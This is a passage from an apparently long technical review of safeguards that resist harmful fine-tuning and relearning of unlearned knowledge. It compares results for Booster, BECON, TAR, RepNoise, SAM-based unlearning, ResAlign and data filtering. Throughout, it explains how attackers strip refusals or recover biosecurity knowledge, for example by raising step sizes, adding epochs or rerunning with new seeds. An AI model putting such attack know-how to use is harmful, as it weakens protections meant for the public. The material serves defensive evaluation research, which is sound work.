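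The competition between benign and harmful gradients may also fade during training. As the model learns the user's task, the benign gradients shrink, and the harmful ones make up a growing part of each update. Even small harmful gradients accumulate over a long enough run.

Booster's results for different amounts of data are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues kept the share of harmful data at 20% and the number of epochs at 20, so using more data also meant more training steps.

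| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful examples | Steps | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, Booster with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 625 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,250 | 9.06 | 5.34 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 1,875 | 31.76 | 28.90 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 39.49 | 41.82 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 3,125 | 44.49 | 48.45 |

Booster's harmful score is close to zero at 625 steps and above 30% at 1,875. A plateau with an edge would produce this pattern, with refusals holding for a while and then failing quickly. The larger runs also contained more varied harmful examples, which could have contributed to the rise. However, in a separate test with a fixed set of 1,000 examples, the score also rose steeply as the number of epochs increased from 10 to 100. The standard test with 1,000 examples therefore ends just before Booster's protection fails, and 2,500 examples is not a large upload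 for a commercial service.

The refusal term improved the score at 1,000 and 1,500 examples but worsened it at 2,000 and above, so it didn't prevent the collapse. This supports the view that changing the model before fine-tuning only delays the damage, and that Antibody resists it longer because it suppresses harmful examples throughout the run. But Antibody's harmful score began to rise substantially when the step size reached 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the standard setting and which a provider can avoid.

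### Who has tested these methods

Booster has the most independent evidence of the three, because the Monash University group that developed Antibody tested it without its Georgia Tech inventors. The Monash group had an interest in showing that its own method was better, but found that Booster more than halved harmful answers on GSM8K, SST2 and AG News.

The BECON paper doesn't add a second test of this kind. Quoc Nguyen, Trung Le and Mehrtash Harandi co-wrote both papers, and the two main comparisons give identical results for the undefended model, Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. BECON's test of Antibody's alignment stage also compares two methods from the same group.

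Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Panacea*. They found that defences that prepare a model before fine-tuning were fragile, because the model could still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps. They propose changing the weights after fine-tuning instead. Tiansheng Huang, the first author of Booster, also co-wrote *Panacea*, so this isn't an outside assessment either, but it is a notable concession from someone who helped develop the approach.

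## Flatness and the recovery of unlearned knowledge

Booster, BECON and Antibody train a model to keep refusing harmful requests, but the model may still know the answers. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model until it can no longer answer questions about a subject such as dangerous biology, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Like refusals, unlearning is fragile, because a little further training can bring the knowledge back. Researchers call this relearning, and some have tried to prevent it by flattening the loss landscape.

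### Forgetting, retaining and relearning

Unlearning uses two data sets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains ordinary material that it should still handle well. The developer minimises

F(θ) + λR(θ),

where F is the forget loss, R is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe relearning as a change δ to the unlearned parameters. The attacker chooses δ to lower a relearning loss, usually the ordinary loss on a small sample of the forget set.

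The simplest forget loss is minus the ordinary loss on the forget set, so that lowering F makes the model worse at predicting those texts. GradDiff uses this approach. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead uses

F = log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ),

where p is the probability the model gives to a forget text, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a small constant. Representation misdirection (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set and changes only a few layers.

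Unlike GradDiff's loss, NPO's levels off as the model forgets. Nguyen and colleagues use β = 0.0225. If unlearning lowers log p by 200, or one unit per token for a 200-token text, F falls from 0.693 to 0.011 and its slope with respect to log p shrinks by a factor of about 46. The attacker's loss, −log p, still has a slope of magnitude 1. The forget loss can therefore be nearly flat where the relearning loss is steep.

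### SAM on the forget loss

Fan and colleagues want the model to stay ignorant even after the worst small change to its parameters. They minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of F(θ + δ), plus λR(θ).

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with the forget loss in place of the usual training loss. The simulated parameter change applies only to the forget loss, so the retain gradient is computed at the original parameters.

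SAM keeps the forget loss low throughout a neighbourhood, whereas a plateau reduces the slope that leads out of it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and relearning changes z according to z = −m + cs, where s is the distance moved. The margin m is the depth of the forgetting, and c is the sensitivity of z to the parameters. With m = 5 and c = 10, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 makes the correct answer more likely than not in 6 steps. The developer could improve this in two ways:

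- Doubling the margin to 10 lowers the worst z within a distance of 0.1 from −4 to −9, but relearning still takes only 11 steps.
- Reducing the sensitivity to 1 lowers the worst z only to −4.9, but relearning takes about 600 steps.

SAM's objective favours the larger margin, and a plateau penalty favours the lower sensitivity.

The two approaches can also coincide. For small r, SAM's objective is approximately F + r‖∇F‖. With GradDiff, F is the negative of the ordinary loss, so ‖∇F‖ is the length of the gradient an attacker would follow, and SAM adds the same kind of penalty as Booster. With NPO, ‖∇F‖ can be small just because the forget loss has levelled off, so the penalty has less effect on the attacker's gradient.

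### Results on dangerous biology

Fan and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with seven billion parameters. They used biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They measured general knowledge with MMLU.

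WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that answers at random has an effectiveness of 0.75. This is the practical maximum, because a model that scored much higher would have to identify the right answers to avoid them. If a model can answer some of the questions and picks at random on the rest, the share it can answer is 1 − (effectiveness / 0.75). An effectiveness of 0.74 then corresponds to about 1% of the questions, and 0.37 to about 51%.

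The table gives effectiveness before and after relearning on random samples from the forget set, averaged over five trials. Relearning lasted one epoch in every column except the last.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
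| NPO + randomised smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO + curvature regularisation | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
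| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RMU + SAM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Randomised smoothing averages the forget loss over random changes to the parameters. The gradient penalty adds ‖∇F‖ to the objective. Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a short step uphill. Weight averaging uses the mean of several checkpoints from late in the unlearning run.

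SAM gave the best or joint best result of the NPO variants in every relearning test, but its advantage over plain NPO shrank as the number of samples grew. By the guessing formula, the SAM model could answer about 7% of the questions without guessing after 20 samples, compared with 24% for plain NPO. After 60 samples, it could answer 40%, compared with 51%. Repeating the same 20 samples instead increased SAM's advantage in effectiveness, from 0.13 after one epoch to 0.22 after three. Sixty different samples also undid more of the SAM model's unlearning than 20 samples repeated three times, although both attacks process the same number of examples.

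The gradient penalty is nearly equivalent to SAM in theory, but it scored 0.43 after three epochs, compared with SAM's 0.59. So either the explanation in terms of ‖∇F‖ is incomplete, or Fan and colleagues tuned one method better than the other.

SAM helped RMU least. RMU changed only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while an attacker can change all of them. When Fan and colleagues applied SAM's simulated change to layers 1 to 7 instead of only these three, the model became more resistant. RMU preserved much more general knowledge than the other methods, with an MMLU accuracy of 0.57 compared with 0.41 to 0.46, so the most resistant models in the table had also lost more of their other abilities.

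The radius in these experiments was usually 0.01. The ten harmful steps that broke Qwen2.5-7B's refusals moved its parameters by 0.071, about seven times as far. Qwen is a different model, but relearning probably also moves the parameters outside the neighbourhood that SAM trains on. Any protection there depends on the loss staying similar beyond the radius.

A larger radius can damage knowledge that the model should keep. Fan and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books on a second benchmark, MUSE. A radius of 0.01 left its score on retained knowledge about the same as plain NPO's (35.48 compared with 34.71), but a radius of 0.1 lowered it to 23.91. Their scores show complete forgetting before the attack at every radius, although they say that the large radius prevented effective forgetting.

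SAM gave only modest protection on MUSE. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.56 for reproducing passages of the books word for word. Unlearning reduced this score to zero, and relearning raised it to 67.52 with NPO and 58.38 with SAM. For a model trained to forget BBC news articles, the original score was 58.29, and relearning brought it back to 56.57 with NPO and 51.47 with SAM.

### BECON against relearning

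Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with BECON on the same model and biosecurity questions. They added BECON's plateau penalty and curvature terms to NPO, then tested relearning with ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set.

| Method | Before relearning | After 3 epochs | After 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| NPO + BECON | about 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

After three epochs, the BECON model still performed at chance, while the NPO model had recovered about 35% of the answers. After 60 samples, the BECON model had recovered 15% and the NPO model 51%.

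BECON did better here than SAM did in the experiments of Fan and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test SAM. Nguyen and colleagues also ran unlearning for 250 steps, while Fan and colleagues ran it for 125. Their three-epoch attack was weaker too, since it reduced plain NPO only to 0.49, compared with 0.37 in the earlier test. The results for 60 samples are easier to compare because plain NPO fell to 0.37 in both papers, while BECON kept 0.64 and SAM kept 0.45.

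An effectiveness of 0.74, like a low harmful score, can miss progress that would show up in the loss on the forget set. Nguyen and colleagues don't report an MMLU score for this experiment, and a model that had lost most of its general knowledge of biology would do just as well on their measure.

The attack was also small. Each update used four examples, so one epoch on 60 samples takes 15 updates. A plateau should be most effective over such a short run, before the parameters have moved far.

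### Unlearning in image generators

Image generators can regain unlearned abilities even when nobody tries to restore them. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had unlearned how to generate sexual images. Several regained much of this ability after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier methods made models safe only at their current parameters and ignored the nearby parameters that fine-tuning might reach.

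Their method, ResAlign, minimises

F(θ) + αR(θ) + β[F(θ′) − F(θ)].

Here F is the negative of the denoising loss on unsafe images, so a low F means the model predicts their noise badly. R keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's, and θ′ denotes the parameters after a simulated fine-tuning run. The bracketed term measures how much forgetting this run undoes. This term resembles Booster's penalty, but ResAlign simulates runs of 5 to 30 steps where Booster simulates one step on harmful data.

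To lower F(θ′), the developer must know how changing θ would change θ′. Tracking this through every fine-tuning step would take too much memory, so Li and colleagues treat θ′ as the point that minimises the fine-tuning loss plus ½‖θ′ − θ‖². For one parameter with curvature h in the fine-tuning loss, moving θ by 1 then moves θ′ by 1/(1 + h). When h is large, fine-tuning ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts, so changing the released model makes little difference.

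For models with many parameters, Li and colleagues estimate this factor by repeated Hessian-vector products. In one dimension with curvature h, their five rounds give 1 − h + h² − h³ + h⁴. This is 0.69 for a curvature of 0.5, close to the exact 0.67, but for a curvature of 2 it is 11 instead of 0.33. They report quick convergence in practice, but the estimate could be badly wrong in any direction with a curvature above 1.

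The ResAlign experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated sexual images for 35.98% of the test prompts before unlearning. The table shows the corresponding percentages for ResAlign and four earlier methods. Fine-tuning updated all the parameters for 200 steps on one of two harmless image collections.

| Method | After unlearning | Fine-tuned on DreamBench++ | Fine-tuned on DiffusionDB |
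|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.77 | 16.61 | 22.09 |
| SafeGen | 11.99 | 31.54 | 33.44 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83 | 10.38 | 29.75 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.88 | 22.38 | 24.74 |
| ResAlign | 0.14 | 1.86 | 6.87 |

ResAlign was far more resistant than the others, and its images were only slightly worse than the original model's (FID 18.18 versus 16.90). The percentage also stayed below 10% for four other image generators after fine-tuning. Users could still teach the model new subjects, such as a particular dog, almost as well as before.

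Li and colleagues explain the result by flatness. They treat fine-tuning as a random change to the parameters, in which case ResAlign's penalty lowers the trace of F's Hessian. But fine-tuning follows gradients, and so do the simulated runs. A low trace also doesn't necessarily mean the landscape is flat, because large negative curvatures lower the trace too.

A test of ResAlign's components also suggests that flatness in one simulated direction isn't enough, and that the method seems to work because it covers many directions that fine-tuning might take. Without the simulated fine-tuning, 22.66% of generated images were sexual after training on DreamBench++. Simulating one fixed kind of run reduced this only to 18.26%. Varying the data between simulations reduced it to 3.22%, and varying the training settings as well reduced it to 1.86%.

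Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. When Li and colleagues mixed unsafe images into the fine-tuning data, every model got worse as the share of unsafe images grew. Most of the earlier methods approached the original model's percentage once 20% of the data was unsafe, while ResAlign stayed well below them. Li and colleagues still doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can always teach the unsafe images as a new task.

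### Hidden or removed

A more basic objection is that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, and by Zora Che and colleagues, to support this. If the objection is right, flatness may only slow the recovery of the hidden knowledge.

Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts and multiplies them all by a single number, the gate, before using them. Setting the gate to zero makes every fact unavailable. An attacker who then trains the model on 20 of the facts only has to increase the gate, which also restores the other 980. If unlearning had erased each fact separately, training on 20 would restore only those 20. A flat region of the loss around zero would slow the gate's increase, but all 1,000 facts would still be stored.

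The relearning results suggest that unlearning blocked access to the knowledge rather than erasing it. After relearning on sixty text samples, the model unlearned with plain NPO went from guessing to answering about half the questions correctly, close to its level before unlearning. So few texts are unlikely to have taught the model that much biology from scratch. Fan and colleagues also tested relearning on news articles, school mathematics and film reviews, none of which teach biosecurity. On all three, plain NPO lost more of its unlearning than NPO with SAM.

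Image generators behave similarly. In *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated images brought back concepts it had unlearned. Even ResAlign's rise from 0.14% to 6.87% after harmless training suggests some of the ability remained.

Recovering unlearned knowledge without any training is the clearest evidence that it was still in the model, because no information is added. Fan and colleagues found that adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around the unlearning, were enough to recover much of what plain NPO had suppressed. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits can also undo unlearning.

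Results with SAM partly answer the objection. With SAM or randomised smoothing, the adversarial prompts no longer lowered unlearning effectiveness. Fan and colleagues trace this to the first few words of each answer, where the smoothed versions changed the model's predictions substantially and plain NPO barely changed them. So flatter unlearning does more than slow gradient descent. But resistance to prompts doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that image generators trained to withstand adversarial prompts could still relearn concepts through fine-tuning.

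Another reply is that removal wouldn't stop a determined attacker either, since anyone with suitable data can train new knowledge into a model. This is a reasonable point about sexual images, which are easy to find, but a weaker one about specialised knowledge of biology. If that knowledge is only hidden, a few dozen texts may be enough to recover it, whereas if it has been removed, an attacker would have to collect all the missing material and train the model on it.

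Some researchers are looking for methods that replace the unwanted knowledge more thoroughly. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a relearning attack can reverse leading unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. It proposes unlearning by memorisation, which resisted the attack better.

A fairer test of removal would compare the unlearned model with one never trained on the forget set. If both needed about the same amount of data to learn the material, the attacker would be gaining little from any hidden knowledge. The WMDP results compare flatter models only with ordinary unlearning and the original model, so BECON's 0.74 could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that 15 or so updates were too few to recover it.

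## How much protection partial flatness gives

Withstanding 15 updates is weak protection, because someone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like. Flatness training shrinks the harmful gradient only near the released parameters, and doesn't reduce it to zero even there, so a large enough attack should eventually succeed. The protection may still be worth having, depending on who the attacker is, how large an attack they need, and how much the defence hinders legitimate users.

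### What counts as protection

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes average-case safety from worst-case security. The first concerns ordinary users who might remove a model's refusals by accident, while the second requires that no attacker can remove them. A defence could prevent most accidental removals and still fail against a determined attacker.

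Few defences can claim security against every attack, so Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

A similar rating for a language model would specify the type of harmful training, the largest training budget tested, the highest harmfulness score reached within that budget, and the loss of accuracy on legitimate tasks. A fine-tuning service can keep every user within the rated budget. With public weights, the rating helps only if most attackers can't exceed that budget.

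### Harmful training of a released model

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON in the open-weight setting by training a defended Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone, using LoRA and AdamW. They ran one series of attacks with different numbers of epochs at a step size of 10⁻⁵, and another with different step sizes for 5 epochs each.

BECON was compared with Booster, Vaccine and two defences designed for open weights, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), searches for parameters that make fine-tuning less likely to undo the safeguard.

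With AdamW, the distance an attack can cover is roughly proportional to the number of epochs times the step size. The table uses this product as the budget, which puts both series on one scale. A budget of 50, for example, means 50 epochs at a step size of 10⁻⁵ or an equivalent attack. The other numbers are harmful scores, in percent.

| Budget | Epochs and step size | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
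|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.47 | 10.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5 at 10⁻⁵ | 42.63 | 13.02 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 at 10⁻⁵ | 50.64 | 16.31 | 8.30 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| 20 | 20 at 10⁻⁵ | 54.51 | 15.74 | 30.04 | 24.32 | 27.47 |
| 25 | 5 at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.08 | 9.63 | 35.62 | 34.48 | 34.33 |
| 50 | 50 at 10⁻⁵ | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 | 48.78 | 50.21 |
| 50 | 5 at 10⁻⁴ | 55.79 | 54.51 | 54.36 | 49.07 | 47.93 |
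| 75 | 75 at 10⁻⁵ | 55.79 | 53.51 | 56.94 | 49.21 | 50.50 |
| 100 | 100 at 10⁻⁵ | 54.94 | 55.79 | 59.37 | 51.93 | 52.50 |
| 250 | 5 at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.08 | 52.36 | 55.94 | 55.65 | 54.79 |
| 500 | 5 at 10⁻³ | 54.94 | 56.08 | 57.80 | 56.22 | 54.51 |

BECON works well up to a budget of 10, but its harmful score rises to 27% at a budget of 20 and to about 50% at a budget of 50. One would expect such an abrupt rise at the edge of a plateau, where the harmful gradient starts to grow.

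An attacker can reach a given budget by training longer or by taking larger steps. With BECON, 50 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 5 epochs at 10⁻⁴ gave similar scores, although the second attack took a tenth of the training time. So the attacker has to cover more distance because of the defence, but doesn't necessarily have to use more computation.

At budgets of 100 and above, all five defences score between 52% and 59%, and TAR stays near 55% from a budget of 20 onwards. A model with practically no refusals left probably scores in this range, since the moderation model won't flag every answer such a model gives. If so, a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the protection remains, and BECON has lost about nine tenths of its protection at a budget of 50.

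Nguyen and colleagues say BECON still resists many of the stronger attacks, while TAR and RepNoise get substantially worse. But after 75 or 100 epochs, BECON's score is only 2 to 5 points lower than the scores of TAR and RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues also describe BECON more cautiously, as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and that description fits the results better.

The delay is hard to measure because the comparison has no undefended model. Vaccine may be the closest substitute, since it doesn't flatten the harmful loss and did no better than ordinary safety training in the fine-tuning-service test on school mathematics. By straight-line interpolation, BECON takes about 12 epochs to reach Vaccine's 10-epoch score and 22 or 23 to reach Vaccine's 20-epoch score, which would be a delay of only 10% to 20%. The delay compared with an undefended model could be longer,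 because Vaccine may give some protection against purely harmful data.

Another test suggests a much longer delay. Nguyen and colleagues trained all the parameters of a BECON model on 100 harmful examples for 5 epochs, after which its harmful score was 5.87%. In the safety-basin experiments of Peng and colleagues, the same number of examples and epochs raised the attack success rate of the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat to 95.4%. However, Peng and colleagues counted missing refusal phrases instead of using a moderation model, and the step sizes may have differed. The full-parameter attacks on BECON also went no further than 5 epochs and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and the LoRA attacks had failed at that budget too.

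The delay from flatness could therefore range from about a tenth of the length of an ordinary attack to many times that length. Testing a model with ordinary safety training at the same budgets would settle this.

### Measured flatness and actual protection

The comparison between BECON and Booster gives little support for the idea that flatness at release predicts protection, which would let a developer rate a model without running dozens of attacks. BECON has the higher VISAGE score (31.81 compared with 18.75). But Booster had the lower harmful score in five of the six attacks that varied the number of epochs, while BECON had the lower score in five of the six that varied the step size.

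The two series share one attack, so there are 11 different attacks. Booster did better in six and BECON in five, and the largest gap was 3.15 points. So although the two models differed clearly in VISAGE, neither was consistently better protected. Two models are too few to rule out a relationship between VISAGE and protection, but a weak one would not be surprising, since random changes rarely point in the direction that harmful training takes.

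BECON's extra curvature terms don't seem to help here either. In the fine-tuning service, the full method's harmful score on school mathematics was less than half of Booster's, but the two methods scored almost the same when the attacker used only harmful data.

One-sided sharpness is more relevant than VISAGE because it is measured along the harmful gradient, but Booster and BECON reduce it only near the released parameters. Measuring the harmful loss and its gradient at several points along the path of a real attack might predict protection better, since it would show where the plateau ends. Nguyen and colleagues report only harmful scores for the open-weight attacks.

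### Random seeds and other details of the test

Most of the scores in the table come from a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little. With one seed, RepNoise misleadingly appeared to beat BECON at budgets of 20 and 25, which led Nguyen and colleagues to repeat these attacks with two more seeds.

| Budget | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
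| 20 | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| 25 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| 25 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise's advantage disappeared with both new seeds. At a budget of 25, the two defences have nearly the same mean score, but BECON still protects better against a deliberate attacker, because someone attacking RepNoise can repeat the run and keep the most harmful model, which scored 46.21%. Repeating the attack on BECON gains almost nothing. The highest score over several runs is therefore a better measure of worst-case security than the mean.

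Qi and colleagues had found the same problem when they tested the RepNoise model that its developers released. They used the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the harmful examples and ran each attack five times. The published results were within the range they observed, but at two of the step sizes, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as an attack on the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat.

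Repeating the original attacks on TAR with different seeds also broke it in some runs. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they used another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changed its settings, or changed the format of the test prompts. A published harmful score can therefore depend on details that an attacker might change without trying to defeat the defence.

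Defences are harder to compare because there is no common test. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as having "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker, and measures of success. It proposes a shared set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

### New harmful data

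An attacker can also choose harmful examples unlike those the developer used. BECON's training data came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked it with PureBad, the separate collection described earlier, the harmful score stayed low on film reviews (2.73%, compared with 15.79% for the undefended model) and news articles (2.96%, compared with 14.50%), as it had on school mathematics.

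On school mathematics, BECON scored 2.48% with PureBad and 2.20% with the same share of BeaverTails data, so changing the source of the harmful examples made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the flat region isn't limited to the training examples. But the test covers only one new data set, and only the fine-tuning service, where benign gradients can outweigh the harmful ones, so it doesn't show how BECON would respond to purely harmful data from a new source. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the protection may weaken if the harmful behaviour is very different from that in the training data.

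### Costs to legitimate users

All users of an open-weight model get the defended version, including the majority who will never attack it. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model defended with BECON with an undefended one on four general tests and after benign fine-tuning on three tasks.

| Test | Without BECON | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.66 | 45.14 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 38.94 | 42.54 |
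| ARC (school science) | 76.30 | 71.74 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 58.96 | 55.26 |
| Film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.90 | 93.50 |
| News articles, after fine-tuning | 84.10 | 88.47 |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.17 | 15.97 |

The model lost 4.56 points on ARC and 3.70 on HellaSwag, enough that a developer whose model competes on such tests might not accept the drop in return for a delay. But the model kept its general knowledge and could still learn new tasks.

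Flatness may not explain all of the losses. The model without BECON seems to have had no additional safety training. It scored 18.17% on school mathematics, compared with 15.97% for the BECON model and 12.23% on clean data for the model with ordinary safety training. To separate the effect of flatness from that of safety training, Nguyen and colleagues would need to run the general tests on the model with ordinary safety training as well.

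SpecDef, which sharply increases the curvature of the loss, has almost the opposite drawbacks. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, it left most benchmark scores nearly unchanged, even at extreme settings. But it makes training on any data fail, so legitimate users can't fine-tune the model either, and allowing them to do so is one of the main reasons for publishing the weights.

### A limit on slowing harmful training

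Could a better method turn the delay into lasting security? Rosati and colleagues prove that this is impossible for one broad class of defences, those that slow training by increasing the largest curvature without changing the model's outputs. The proof has two parts:

1. The defender can increase the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the rest of the network, such as the activation functions, has limited slopes and curvatures.
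2. An attacker who understands the defence can undo such a change by training a larger version of the model. If the defender has multiplied the relevant quantity by M, a model about k times as large reduces the factor to the k-th root of M.

Suppose the attacker can train normally once the factor is down to 10. If M is one million, the attacker needs a model about 6 times as large. If the defender squares M to one trillion, this rises to about 12 times. The required model size therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

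Rosati and colleagues checked this by attacking SpecDef on a small language model. Undoing the defence took about 4 times as many parameters at one multiplier setting and 10 times as many when the multiplier was a hundred times larger. The attack's overhead rose faster than the simple formula suggests but was still modest. In the most demanding case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

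The theorem doesn't directly cover plateaus because it concerns changes in curvature that leave the model's outputs the same. Booster and BECON instead use training to change the slope of the harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues still apply their conclusion to any open-weight defence that works by slowing harmful training, but for methods outside the theorem they rely on arguments and earlier findings instead of a proof. They also report that defences which flatten the curvature are even easier to undo than SpecDef.

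The step-size results for BECON support their earlier point that a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps. These results don't test the theorem, although Nguyen and colleagues cite it when they suggest that the similar scores under strong attacks reflect a limit shared by current defences. Those attacks were ordinary fine-tuning runs, not the specialised attack in the proof. The similar scores could also mean that each defence failed and the models reached the same maximum.

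The theorem also does not rule out defences that work by means other than slowing training. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware checks and forms of encryption that restrict how someone can use a model. Their analysis excludes attackers who can train a comparable model from scratch, because no change to the released weights would stop them.

### The case for a delay

A defence that only delays harmful training can still be useful. Rosati and colleagues consider the delay worthwhile when there is no deliberate attacker, because it makes the model less likely to lose its refusals by accident. The delay can also deter people with little skill or computing power. Qi and colleagues accept that defences which fail in the worst case may still make some attacks harder.

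But for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, the extra computing cost is small. In the *Antibody* experiments, an ordinary fine-tuning run of 20 epochs on 1,000 examples took 0.26 hours. At that speed, 100 epochs would take about 1.3 hours, and an attacker who raises the step size may not need the extra time. The extra training would cost more for a much larger model, but the organisations most likely to misuse such a model could probably afford it. The main benefit may be that some inexperienced attackers will try the usual settings, see little effect and give up.

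The case for partial flatness is stronger in a fine-tuning service, where the user can't choose the step size or the number of epochs. Even on purely harmful data, BECON's score was only 3.43% after 10 epochs, but it was 27.47% after 20, the length of the standard service test. A provider would have to cap the number of epochs carefully and check that users can still learn their tasks within that limit.

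A delay also gives a provider time to test the model's refusals partway through each run and stop the run if the harmful score starts to rise. This works better if the refusals weaken over many steps than if they disappear after a few. No one can intervene like this once the weights are public.

### Filtering the training data

For dangerous knowledge, there is an alternative to hiding it behind a plateau: the developer can leave it out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

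1. Search every document for terms on a list of suspicious keywords, and keep the document if it contains fewer than two.
2. Give the remaining documents to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them.

A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document that the keyword search finds, which was 8.42% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

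The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues found that this was more than ten times the resistance of defences added after training. Filtering leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover, so it doesn't depend on small gradients.

Rosati and colleagues compared a filtered model with several unlearned ones, including one trained with SAM to flatten the forget loss. They counted the training steps each model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The table covers two step sizes, the larger three times the smaller.

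| Model | Accuracy before attack | Training steps needed, smaller steps | Training steps needed, larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | more than 510 | 126 |

With the smaller steps, SAM made little difference to ordinary unlearning. With the larger ones, its advantage of 17 steps was within the variation between seeds. The filtered model lasted at least 12 times as long as the SAM model with the smaller steps and twice as long with the larger ones, even though it started closer to 60%.

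The comparison probably makes filtering look somewhat better than it is. The filtered model has a different design and training history from Llama-3.1-8B. O'Brien and colleagues trained its unfiltered counterpart only until it reached about 50% on these questions, so the 60% target required the filtered model to learn more than filtering had removed. The unfiltered counterpart's accuracy would be a fairer target.

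Filtering also requires training a new model from scratch, whereas a developer can add a plateau to an existing one. And it works only for harm that depends on specialised knowledge. Almost any capable language model can write a threatening message, so preventing that still depends on refusals, which Booster and BECON are designed to protect.

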